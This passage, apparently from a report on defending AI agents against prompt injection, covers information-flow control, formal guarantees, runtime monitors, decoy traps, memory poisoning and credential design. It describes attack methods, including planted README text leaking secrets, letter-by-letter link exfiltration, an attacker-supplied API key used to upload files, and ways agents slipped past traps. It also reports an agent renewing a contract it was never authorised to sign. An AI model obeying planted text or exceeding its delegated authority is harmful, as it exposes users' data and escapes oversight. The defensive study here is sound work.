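The tests left out the restricted answers described in step 3, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most of the benchmark. It is therefore still unknown how much those answers would help and how often attackers could exploit them.

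### The property that FIDES guarantees

The confidentiality guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Take two possible starting states of the agent's data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that have the same public data but different secrets. Let *g* stand for the combined effect of the tool calls in a run. Explicit secrecy requires that

if *d*₁ =_L *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =_L *g*(*d*₂),

where =_L means that the public data is the same. The calls may therefore not copy a secret into anything the attacker can see.

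The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it doesn't cover what an attacker learns from the agent's choice of calls. For example, an agent could read private notes and then send "1" if they mention a merger and "0" if they don't. Each message is a public constant, so it passes the check, but it still reveals whether the notes mention a merger.

A stricter property, noninterference, would rule this out by requiring that nothing the attacker sees depends on a secret. Costa and colleagues rejected it because an agent that had read anything secret could then use almost no tools with publicly visible effects.

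### Planning for fewer approvals

A refused call doesn't have to end the task, because the harness can ask the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to information-flow control because it compares a protected agent that gets no human help with an undefended agent that may do anything, although real products often ask for approval before consequential actions.

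They propose counting the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. They also propose TCR@*k*, the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals each. TCR@0 is the share it completes with no human help.

Prudentia adds three things to FIDES. It gives the planning model the labels and policies so the model can avoid steps that would break them. It prompts the model to justify opening a variable and to list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It also lets the user endorse a piece of untrusted text at the model's request, which changes the text's label to trusted. If an email contains ten legitimate tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

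The table gives results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. The ordinary agent needed approval for every consequential action.

| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The improvement over FIDES was larger with o4-mini. Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 and completed 75.7%.

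Prudentia also stopped every attack in WASP, a benchmark of 84 cases in which an agent uses simulated copies of GitLab and Reddit. Planted text diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. Prudentia needed no approvals, but the legitimate tasks only involved posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text.

These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user approves every request. For runs with attacks, Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user rejects every malicious request. Endorsement makes this assumption more important, because a user who endorses a README without noticing a planted paragraph makes the paragraph trusted, and the agent can then act on it without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of the approval screen to later work.

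### Six designs for narrower agents

Developers can get some of this protection without labels by restricting what the agent does after it reads untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that such text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The designs follow this principle to different degrees.

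| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Make the answer about its own document wrong |
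| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads untrusted text | Change the values stored in variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and the quarantined model | Change the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

(The last design is mainly for planted text that reaches the agent through the user's own prompt.)

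With plan then execute, the status-report agent would first commit to reading the README, writing the report and uploading it, so the planted paragraph couldn't add a step that reads `.env`. But if the plan already included that step, perhaps to check a setting, the paragraph could still get the secret into the report, because the model writing the body would have read both the paragraph and the secret.

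Coding agents are a hard case because they often have to read an error message before they can choose the next step. In the safest design Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest, a quarantined model converts outside code and documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. The agent would see no examples or explanations, which would make it much less useful. The researchers think agents built on current language models are unlikely to be both general-purpose and reliably secure, and they recommend building agents for specific applications instead.

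### The fence theorem

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee for agents that plan first and then execute. Noninterference would be too strict for such agents, because many tasks reveal private data on purpose. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell other people when its owner is free.

Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose model never obeys planted text. A pair of possible secrets counts as a leak if some text from the attacker would let the attacker tell the two apart by watching the agent. An agent is relatively secure if each of its leaks is also a leak of the reference agent. Under this definition, the meeting assistant may reveal the calendar, because a genuine request would have revealed it too, but not a password-reset code, because no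 email would make the reference agent send one.

The theorem is about a monitor with a "fence". The monitor keeps a set *C* of tools that the agent may use. Whenever the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor removes a fixed set *R* from it, so that *C* becomes *C* \ *R*. Let *I* be the set of tools that planted text could make the model call, and let *G*(*v*) be the tools that a trusted input *v* grants to the agent. If

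*I* ⊆ *R*, and *G*(*v*) ∩ *R* = ∅ for every trusted input *v*,

then, for every plan,

Leaks(agent with fence) ⊆ Leaks(reference agent with fence).

Planted text causes no additional leaks if, at the agent's first untrusted read, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. They differ only when the real agent's model follows planted instructions, which it can do only after reading them. By then, the monitor has revoked every tool the instructions could make the model call, so the call fails and the attacker sees nothing. The reference agent waits during the failed call. Both agents then carry out the next planned step, with their monitors in the same state. Each run of the real agent therefore matches a run of the reference agent in which the attacker sees the same things.

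Dongol wrote the definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. Claude Code helped to generate the proofs, but the result doesn't depend on trusting it, since Isabelle checked them. The theorem has several conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text.
- Each planted instruction produces a single tool call. An instruction that could run a whole program might overwrite a value that the plan later sends.
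- The timing of the model's obedience follows a schedule fixed in advance. It can't depend on a secret or on the monitor's earlier decisions.
- The attacker sees the content and order of messages, but not their timing. A difference in the number of messages doesn't count as a leak either.
- Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker can't see when the monitor refuses one.
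- Tools don't return data that depends on the call. This excludes a search engine that the attacker controls.

The basic theorem covers runs that end. A second version covers agents that run indefinitely, provided the model always eventually stops following planted text and returns to its plan. In that version, the monitor may restore the tools when the agent starts a new session that keeps nothing from the untrusted text.

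The first condition excludes the coding agent in the status-report task, whose model chooses each call as it goes. Even if the developer fixed the plan in advance, the fence would require the monitor to revoke the upload tool when the agent read the README, because planted text there could trigger a call to that tool. The legitimate report would then fail too. This loss doesn't affect the theorem's guarantee, because the reference agent fails in the same way. A monitor that refused every call would also be relatively secure.

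The fence suits tasks that need no outside contact after the agent reads untrusted content, such as summarising an email for the user. Dongol shows that the fence comes too late if it revokes the sending tool after the agent reads the email, even if the agent has not yet read a secret, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session and send it before the tool is revoked.

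Alternatively, the agent can reply if the user approves the exact message. Dongol proves that this prevents leaks through the content and order of messages, but an attacker who can measure their timing may still learn whether a private value equals the approved text. Approving only the tool is much weaker, because planted text can make the agent use up the approval on a message the attacker chose.

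### What the proofs leave out

Labels can be wrong. A system that marks `.env` as secret will still release a password from that file if the same password appears on a wiki page marked public. Costa and colleagues mention that a company might use a detector to decide which documents to relabel as trusted, but they warn against weakening the guarantee this way. An attacker's document that got past the detector would be labeled trusted, so the guarantee would be only as strong as the detector.

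Policies can be wrong too. For the WASP test, Kolluri and colleagues classed scrolling and moving the pointer over a page as harmless, which they considered reasonable for the two sites in the test. On a site where scrolling or moving the pointer triggers an action, the same policy would let planted text trigger that action.

The guarantees don't cover side channels unless a proof specifically includes them. Costa and colleagues exclude the timing of network traffic, the size of its packets, and the choice of calls. Visible refusals can also leak information. In one of Dongol's examples, an error message reveals whether the user has granted access to an internal tool.

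Misleading content can do harm without changing any of the agent's actions. An email may cause the quarantined model to return an empty summary or the wrong meeting time, which the agent will then deliver as planned. This may matter little for a routine message, but a false answer harms a user who asked the agent to compare two contracts or recommend a medicine. A policy can require the values to be trusted as well as the decision, but it would then reject every summary of untrusted text.

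An implementation may also fail to match the system in the proof. Isabelle checked Dongol's theorem, not the code of a product. The theorem assumes that showing the user an answer has no effect the attacker can see. Dongol's paper gives loading an image as an example of such an effect, and EchoLeak used that route. Commey's eight flaws show that the code for a design with clear rules can still contain mistakes.

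### Use in products

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that the company had released FIDES to outside developers as part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels through tool calls automatically. Microsoft's documentation also describes a third confidentiality level for data tied to a user's identity. FIDES protects users only if an agent's developers use it and get the labels and policies right.

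Adoption in finished products is less advanced. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes based on GitHub Copilot CLI, Agent Framework and MCP. One scenario is an attack through a public GitHub issue, like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated. A permitted-flow policy with correct labels would also have stopped Manifold Security's attack on Azure DevOps, because the agent copied a wiki page into a comment that the attacker could read, and the attacker had no permission to read the wiki page.

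## Trials of detecting and stopping a hijacked agent

Rules and labels allow or block an action before it happens. A monitor can instead let the agent work, watch for behaviour its task doesn't explain, and then cut off its access. Some attacks will succeed under this approach, so it depends on the monitor reacting quickly. A monitor that detects a leak after half a second can save most of a large dataset, but not a password, which will already have leaked.

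### How AEGIS watches an agent

Li and colleagues built a monitor called AEGIS for scientific computing clusters, where many researchers share machines and storage. If a user works on three projects, an agent hijacked during one can read the data from all three. The cluster must also let the agent contact its model's provider over an encrypted connection, and an attacker can hide stolen data in those requests.

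AEGIS works in four steps:

1. **Set a profile.** The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use. It also limits how much data the agent may read and send, how long it may run, and whether it may share data with other agents. The user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.
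2. **Record system calls.** A system call is a program's request to the operating system. Probes on each machine record six kinds, which cover opening, reading and writing files, connecting to the network, sending data, and starting programs. By default, AEGIS sends a signed record to a central verifier every second.
3. **Compare the record with the profile.** The verifier rates each violation as minor, moderate, severe or critical. It also compares the records of different agents, because one hijacked agent could leave data in a shared file for another to send out.
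4. **Respond.** For a minor violation, AEGIS limits the agent's processor time and memory. For a moderate one, it removes the agent's access to shared files. It pauses the job after a severe violation, and after a critical one it ends the job and revokes the credentials.

The probes cover scripts as well as the agent's own tools. They count the bytes an agent sends but don't examine the content. In the status-report task, a profile that let the agent read `.env` and contact the reporting service would therefore permit the leak, unless the upload exceeded the data limit.

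### What AEGIS detected

Li and colleagues wrote four attacks. The first planted instructions in a shared data file, and the second in a temporary folder used by several people's jobs. The third used a malicious tool, and the fourth used two hijacked agents that passed data between them. On a real machine, AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds.

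The detection delay mostly reflects the reporting schedule. Li and colleagues started each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval, and AEGIS detected it when the interval ended. With a ten-second interval, detection took five seconds. Li and colleagues don't report how long AEGIS then took to pause a job or revoke a credential.

They then replayed the attacks in a simulation, switching off parts of AEGIS one at a time. Switching off the data limits, the rules on sensitive files, the comparison between agents or the attack signatures let exactly one attack through. The signatures are patterns found in known injections, such as commands encoded in Base64. AEGIS detected all four attacks with the signatures on, but only three with them off, which is the default.

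The 100% detection rate is weak evidence about attacks that Li and colleagues did not write. One of the four attacks was detected only because of the signatures, and the same people wrote the attack and the signatures. An attacker who knew the signatures could reword the attack to avoid them, as attackers did against guardrails. Even if the four attacks were a random sample of real ones, detecting all four would be compatible with a true detection rate below 50%.

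The simulation is better evidence that a monitor needs several kinds of check. A profile with only file-path rules caught none of the attacks. Three simpler defences (a network leak scanner, file auditing and a strict sandbox) each caught two attacks, and a monitor that checked each agent separately caught none.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 ordinary actions across six workflows. That sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1% per action, which could interrupt more than half of 100-action jobs.

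### Fake tools and fake credentials

A trap, which is something no legitimate task would touch, can reveal a hijacked agent without a profile of everything the agent may do. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) describes a system that adds three fake tools to an agent's list, including one named `export_all_user_data`. The system also plants five fake credentials, such as an access key and an administrator's password, and searches every tool call for them. A third check compares the values in each call with a list of approved account numbers, email domains and web addresses. The system makes these checks before the harness runs the call, so it could block the call as well as raise an alarm.

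Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield in AgentDojo's four environments, with 512 attack attempts on each of four models.

| Agent's model | Attempts that raised an alarm | Times a fake tool raised it | Times the approved list raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

The low percentages include many attacks that the models ignored. Rassul and Rashid report that AgentShield caught 117 of the 129 attacks that succeeded on GPT-4o mini (90.7%) and all 125 that succeeded on GPT-5 mini.

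The same paper reports attack success rates of 10.0% for GPT-4o mini and zero for GPT-5 mini, which are hard to reconcile with those totals. The totals of 129 and 125 may include attacks that the agent started to follow but didn't complete. If a suspicious tool call was enough to count as success, a high detection rate would be almost guaranteed.

Most of the alarms came from the approved list, which is an ordinary rule on arguments. A developer who has such a list could use it to refuse calls without setting any traps. According to Rassul and Rashid's description of the design, the fake credentials did not contribute in the standard tests because the simulated agents never browsed the files that held them. The fake credentials did catch attacks written specifically to steal credentials.

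AgentShield raised no false alarms when GPT-4o mini ran AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks five times each (485 runs). Rassul and Rashid did not repeat this test on the other models. A real company would have trouble keeping its approved list complete because its customers and suppliers change.

AgentShield monitors tool calls, so it doesn't have to interpret the language of an attack. On GPT-5 mini, it flagged 42.2% of English attempts and 39.1% of Kurdish ones. Protect AI's text detector, by contrast, flagged 97.5% of harmless Kurdish text.

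### Attackers who know about the traps

Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks for an attacker who knew about AgentShield. In some, the attacker knew only that a defence existed. Others named the fake tools, and the rest used full knowledge of all three checks. In 1,728 planned runs, 84 attacks succeeded, and seven of those escaped detection, all on the two open models, Llama and DeepSeek. In some of the seven, Llama added spaces to a bank account number, so it no longer matched the entry AgentShield looked for. In the others, DeepSeek put stolen credentials in a password-change field that AgentShield didn't check.

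Some of the planted text warned agents that a tool was a trap, but these warnings did not reliably keep agents away. Agents called fake tools 87 times across all the tests. Rassul and Rashid wrote the attacks in advance and did not revise them after each failure, so this was a weaker test than the adaptive searches against guardrails.

*Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test of whether an attacking agent called Rouxii could identify honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders. Rouxii identified 97% of them when its prompt described the signs to look for, but only 19% without that help. Planted text could contain similar advice on spotting traps, although recognising a decoy server is a different task from choosing among tools.

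An attacker can also avoid the traps without recognising them. AgentShield misses any attack that uses approved tools, values and recipients, such as the leak to the reporting service. A fake key in `.env` might catch an agent that uploaded the whole file as plain text, but not one that sent only the real password.

### Where a trap has to be

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested whether attacking agents would fall for decoys when a real weakness was also available. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that revealed a working key. Ghifiardi added decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a fake key. In both sessions with decoys, the agent ignored them, took the working key from the debugging page and exported the records.

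Ghifiardi then changed the debugging page itself and ran 60 sessions with a smaller model.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent exported records | Sessions in which the service cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| Removed | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Reveals a fake key | 0/20 | 19/20 |

Removing the real key prevented every theft, so the fake key could not reduce thefts further. The fake key identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions, and the service could then block that client without affecting others. A company that has fixed the weakness may still want to know which agent attacked, because the same agent could attack something else.

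The experiment also showed that a legitimate agent can touch a trap. In one of Ghifiardi's multi-agent tests, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt, but it read the debugging page, chose the fake key instead and lost access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends reversible responses, such as the 15-minute block used in these tests.

### How much data leaves before the cut-off

Suppose a hijacked agent starts sending out data and the monitor recognises the violation in its next record. Let *r* be the rate at which the agent can send data, *Δ* the monitoring interval, and *d* the delay between the end of that interval and the moment when the agent loses access. The amount lost, *L*, is at most

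*L* ≤ *r*(*Δ* + *d*).

The worst case is a leak that starts just after the monitor sends a record, because nearly a full interval passes before the next one. If a leak starts at a random moment, the next record comes half an interval later on average.

For example, if an agent sends 10 megabytes per second, a one-second interval and a one-second response delay let it send up to 20 megabytes before it loses access.

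| Data | Size | Time needed to send it | Largest share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | 3 kilobytes | 0.0003 seconds | All of it |
| Customer table | 50 megabytes | 5 seconds | 40% |
| Research dataset | 1 terabyte | About 28 hours | 0.002% |

Faster monitoring would not protect the key, because the monitoring interval and the delay would have to total less than 0.3 milliseconds, and the shortest interval Li and colleagues tested was 100 milliseconds. Slowing the connection enough to protect the key would limit the agent to 1.5 kilobytes per second, too little for the long requests that agents send to their models. Protecting a key therefore requires a control that keeps the agent from reading or sending it.

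AEGIS's results fit this calculation. The agents sent 50 to 519 bytes before detection, and even the smallest amount could hold a 40-character access key. These amounts nearly match the full payload of each simulated attack, so the attacks had probably finished before AEGIS detected them. None of the attacks tried to move a large dataset, the kind of theft AEGIS should limit best.

The bound doesn't apply to a leak that the monitor never detects. An agent that hides 100 bytes in each of 10,000 ordinary requests can send a megabyte without exceeding a limit on any single request. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) proposes adding up suspected leakage across a conversation, but describes its current score as approximate.

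### Which harms a cut-off can limit

The same reasoning applies to actions other than sending data. Stopping TrendAI's ticket-sorting agent after it had encrypted the customers' email addresses would not have restored them. Similarly, stopping an agent after it had made a single large payment would not reverse the payment.

A cut-off is more useful when the harm takes many steps, such as copying a large archive or paying many accounts one at a time. It can also slow an attack that spreads from one agent to another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives an invented example with two types of agent, A and B. Each hijacked type A agent hijacks an average of 0.75 other type A agents and 0.40 type B agents before defenders remove it. Each hijacked type B agent hijacks an average of 0.55 type A agents and 0.45 other type B agents.

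Neither kind could keep the attack going alone, because each infects fewer than one new victim of its own kind on average, but together they can. The growth factor per generation is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these four numbers, which is 1.092, so the attack grows by about 9% each generation. In Matsuoka's model, the number of new victims is proportional to how long a hijacked agent stays active. Cutting every hijacked agent's active time by 10% would therefore lower the factor to about 0.98, and the attack would tend to die out. The model assumes that agents infect others independently, which is unlikely if they share credentials or memory.

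### Why revocation takes time

In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a client logged in to a decoy service and then tried to use a valid key. The system refused the request at most 303 milliseconds after the login began, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. Revocation was quick partly because every request passed through one gateway, which could block the client immediately.

A credential accepted by many services is harder to revoke. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) explains that every service must be told of the revocation. Alternatively, each service can check the credential online at every use, which slows every transaction. Credentials that expire after a few minutes limit the delay, but in five minutes an agent could still send 3 gigabytes at the rate in the example above.

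Traps add another delay because the agent has to touch one before it sets off an alert. When Ghifiardi ran several attacking agents together, three of them used the fake key and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving it. An agent with another way to send data could have done so in that time.

### Cleaning up after an attack

Stopping the agent doesn't disable a key that the attacker has already copied, so the company also has to rotate its credentials by issuing new ones and cancelling the old ones. It should do this for every credential the agent could read, because an encoded copy may have left no recognisable trace in the logs.

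Planted instructions may also remain in files or memory that the agent will reload. Matsuoka recommends that a company first revoke the agents' credentials, block outside connections, turn off synchronisation between agents and make shared storage read-only. Investigators can then save the logs and rebuild whatever the attack could have changed.

| Where instructions can remain | How to remove them |
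|---|---|
| The current conversation | Clear it and isolate the document that carried them |
| Memory and search indexes | Rebuild them from records with a known source |
| Start-up instructions and settings | Restore a signed copy from a place the agent can't change |
| Plugins, hooks and packages | Uninstall them, rebuild the software and replace every credential they could reach |
| Templates and loading code supplied with the model | Reinstall them |

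The Mini Shai-Hulud malware, which spread through about 323 npm packages in May 2026, shows why the settings matter. According to Matsuoka, it added a command to Claude Code's settings that ran at the start of each session, and a VS Code task that ran when someone opened the project. Both restarted the program that collected credentials and looked for other projects to infect. This was ordinary malware, but a hijacked agent that can write to the same files could add similar commands, as Commey's scripted attacks did.

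The order of the repairs also matters, because a developer who created new keys on an infected computer before removing those commands could lose the new keys too. Restoring a backup made after the planted text arrived can also bring the attack back. Matsuoka recommends keeping at least one backup offline or under separate administration, so that a hijacked agent can't alter it.

### Planted text in an agent's memory

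Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions and retrieve them when a new task seems related. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a single planted instruction could affect an agent running GPT-5.6 Luna through five memory systems. The researchers arranged AgentDojo tasks into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions and added the instruction to one tool result in the first session. Each later session began with a fresh context and whatever the memory system retrieved.

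| Memory system | Runs that stored some of the planted text | Runs with a successful attack in a later session | The same, after the attacker improved the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 38.7% | 66.7% |

For the last column, another model rewrote the planted text after seeing how earlier versions performed in separate practice runs. The systems' results differ partly because of retrieval. Graphiti usually stored the text but often did not retrieve it, while A-MEM retrieved it in about nine out of ten later sessions.

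An attack can enter memory without doing anything a monitor would notice. With the improved text and Mem0, the attack succeeded during the first session in 9.7% of runs and in at least one later session in 39.8%. Investigators who looked only at the session with visible harm could miss the earlier one in which the instruction arrived.

Deleting the original note may not be enough either, because agents wrote the instruction into new notes as they worked. With A-MEM and the improved text, about 63% of sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved at least one later copy, and 13% retrieved only copies.

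Waiting doesn't reliably remove the problem. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, the effect faded in four of the systems, but with Letta the attack still succeeded on about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, Letta had no successful attacks in later sessions, while Memora had at least one in 45.2% of runs. In *MemPoison* (2026), a different attack kept a high success rate after as many as 40 rounds of harmless conversation.

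Correcting the agent in conversation leaves the stored instruction in place. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes an agent that accepts a correction, then returns to the attacker's choice of tool when it retrieves the old memory. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content made the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save false memories about their users, and that prompt-based defences worked inconsistently. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory.

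Matsuoka recommends recording the source of every memory and the notes the agent derived it from. A company could then delete everything that came from a malicious document, including rewritten copies. Yang and colleagues leave tests of memory defences to later work, so it is unclear how completely such deletion would clean a real system's memory. Without these records, it is safer to restore the memory to a date before the malicious document arrived, though this loses the useful notes written since.

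## Credentials, permissions and approvals in practice

After an agent is hijacked, the company has to replace every credential the agent could read. Developers can reduce the number of those credentials in advance by giving the agent less access, but they can't remove access the task needs. So many products also ask a person to approve risky actions, although in one large test people approved most of the harmful ones.

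### Reducing what an agent holds

In the status-report task, a careless set-up might give the agent the developer's own account, a reporting token that never expires and a `.env` file full of production passwords. Five common measures would each reduce the damage a compromised agent could do.

| Measure | In the status-report task | Harm it prevents | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | The token can only submit reports | Deleting old reports or changing the service's settings | Submitting a report that contains a secret |
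| Short lifetime | The token expires after an hour | Use of a stolen token the next day | Anything the attacker does within the hour |
| Separate identity | The agent has its own account | Access to everything else the developer can open | Misuse of whatever the agent's account can open |
| Delegation per task | The agent gets new credentials for each report | Use of access left over from other tasks | Misuse of the access this task needs |
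| Credential proxy | A separate process adds the token to each request | Theft of the token | Harmful requests that the proxy sends during the session |

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains how a company can delegate access to an agent one task at a time. When an employee gives an agent a task, the company's systems create a token tied to that employee and that running agent. The harness exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers one resource and one kind of action. An action outside the original scope needs a new grant or a stronger approval. To stop the agent early, the company must both end the task and revoke the agent's credentials, because neither step guarantees the other.

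Even a narrow permission can't encode a task's purpose. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that pays invoices notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so it can keep working. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

A separate identity also helps investigators, because the logs can show which agent acted and for whom. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, often found agents that instead held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. A colleague could then use that person's access without planting any text. NVIDIA recommends that each agent answer only named users and have no more permissions than the person asking.

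### What a credential proxy hides

McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security vendor Sophos, describes two kinds of proxy. With the simpler kind, the agent calls a tool by name, and the proxy fetches the secret from a vault, adds it to the request and returns only the response, so the secret never enters the model's context. However, the agent still writes the request's address, so if the proxy doesn't check that address, a hijacked agent can make it send the secret to the attacker's server.

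The stricter kind, which McKerchar calls a sealed tool, lets the agent choose only the tool and its parameters. A broker then makes the call in a fixed format to a fixed set of addresses. Someone has to define every tool in advance, and the agent can't try out an unfamiliar service. McKerchar found no single project that provides the whole design.

Neither kind stops the agent from misusing a service, because a compromised agent "doesn't need a secret to abuse an API", as McKerchar puts it. In TrendAI's ticket-sorting demonstration, a proxy could have hidden the database password, but the agent would still have encrypted every customer's email address.

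In the status-report task, a proxy for the reporting token would not protect the passwords in `.env`. The developer would have to move those out of the agent's reach too, which is difficult if the agent runs tests that need them. Environment variables are a common alternative to a file, but they are no safer because an agent that can run commands can print them. NVIDIA's team also found tokens in Git repositories, command histories and files where command-line tools save logins.

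If the agent must see some credentials, the developer can make them less valuable. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his blog, Willison (2026) advises giving coding agents only credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. Instructions planted in a README could still make the agent leak a test database's password, but the attacker would gain little from it.

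An attacker can also supply a credential instead of stealing one. Willison describes an attack by the security company PromptArmor on Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Cowork could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's service for developers. Text planted in the attack contained the attacker's key for that service, and the agent used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. A proxy that replaced every key sent to that domain with the user's own would have put the files in the user's account instead.

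### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

The measures so far limit one credential or service at a time. Two widely used design rules deal with combinations. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. He doubts that guardrails can prevent this, since he considers stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security, so he advises users to avoid the combination. His warning was mainly for people who connect tools from different suppliers through MCP, because a vendor can fix a leak in its own product but not in a combination that a user has assembled.

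Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest of the three to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI released in June 2026, does this by limiting outbound requests. The mode doesn't stop planted text from reaching the model or making its answers wrong. OpenAI's head of security recommended it for people at higher risk and said users lose some functionality.

Removing every way to send data takes care, because even the choice of which page to open can carry information. Anthropic had blocked Claude's web tool from opening addresses the model made up, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and planted instructions telling Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. The addresses Claude requested spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic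 has since stopped the tool from following such links.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's rule. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person or another reliable check should supervise the agent. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes making changes as well as sending messages, so the Rule of Two covers TrendAI's encryption attack, in which no data left the company. An agent may also switch properties during a session. For example, it could research a topic on the web, then lose its outside connection before opening internal files.

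The agent in the status-report task reads a README that outsiders can edit, can open `.env` and uploads a report, so it seems to have all three properties. The developer could remove any one of them:

- To remove A, the harness could show the agent only text by approved authors. The report would then miss anything that outsiders had contributed.
- To remove B, the agent could work on a copy of the project without `.env` or other private data. This is probably the best choice, because a status report doesn't need the passwords.
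- To remove C, a person could read the report and send it. This works only if the person notices the secret.

Meta's examples suggest a fourth choice, limiting where the agent can send data, but this would not stop the leak. Meta counts an email agent as lacking property C if it can write only to trusted recipients. By that reasoning, an agent that can upload only to the approved reporting service already follows the rule. Yet the secret still got through Singh and Srinivasa's broker under the same restriction. The restriction does make it harder for an outsider to collect the secret.

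McKerchar objects that the most useful agents need all three properties, because people want an agent to read their data, understand outside information and act on both. He says pilot projects fail when companies restrict their agents too much. Meta concedes that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as a background process with nobody available to approve its actions.

This criticism is strongest for assistants that handle a whole inbox or codebase in one session. The status report shows that a narrower task may need less than its usual set-up provides. When a task does need all three, Meta's rule relies on supervision, usually by a person. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it.

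### Reports from real use

Many developers don't limit their agents' access. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half worked on projects with sensitive data, and 38% worked on production systems. Only 53% said they restricted what their agents could access, and 20% said they logged or audited what the agents did. The researchers recruited people through LinkedIn and a paid survey site, so the sample doesn't represent all developers. Respondents may also be less careful in practice than they reported.

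*Phishing the agent* (Kirk and Daly, 2026) describes tests of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people often control through a chat app. Kirk and Daly work for Okta, which sells software for managing the identities and access of people and agents. In one test, an agent had to complete a form on a mock pie shop's website. The form asked for an email address, and in that field the agent entered every credential it had, including a password and a GitHub token. The website contained no planted instructions. But the agent used a small model designed to run without the usual safety restrictions, so the test is weak evidence about leading models.

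In another test, Kirk and Daly assumed that an attacker had taken over the Telegram account a user controlled the agent from. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The attacker asked for a login token but told the agent to display it in a window on the computer, saying that showing it in the chat would be unsafe. The agent agreed. The attacker then reset the agent so that it forgot this exchange, and asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent posted a screenshot showing the token to the chat.

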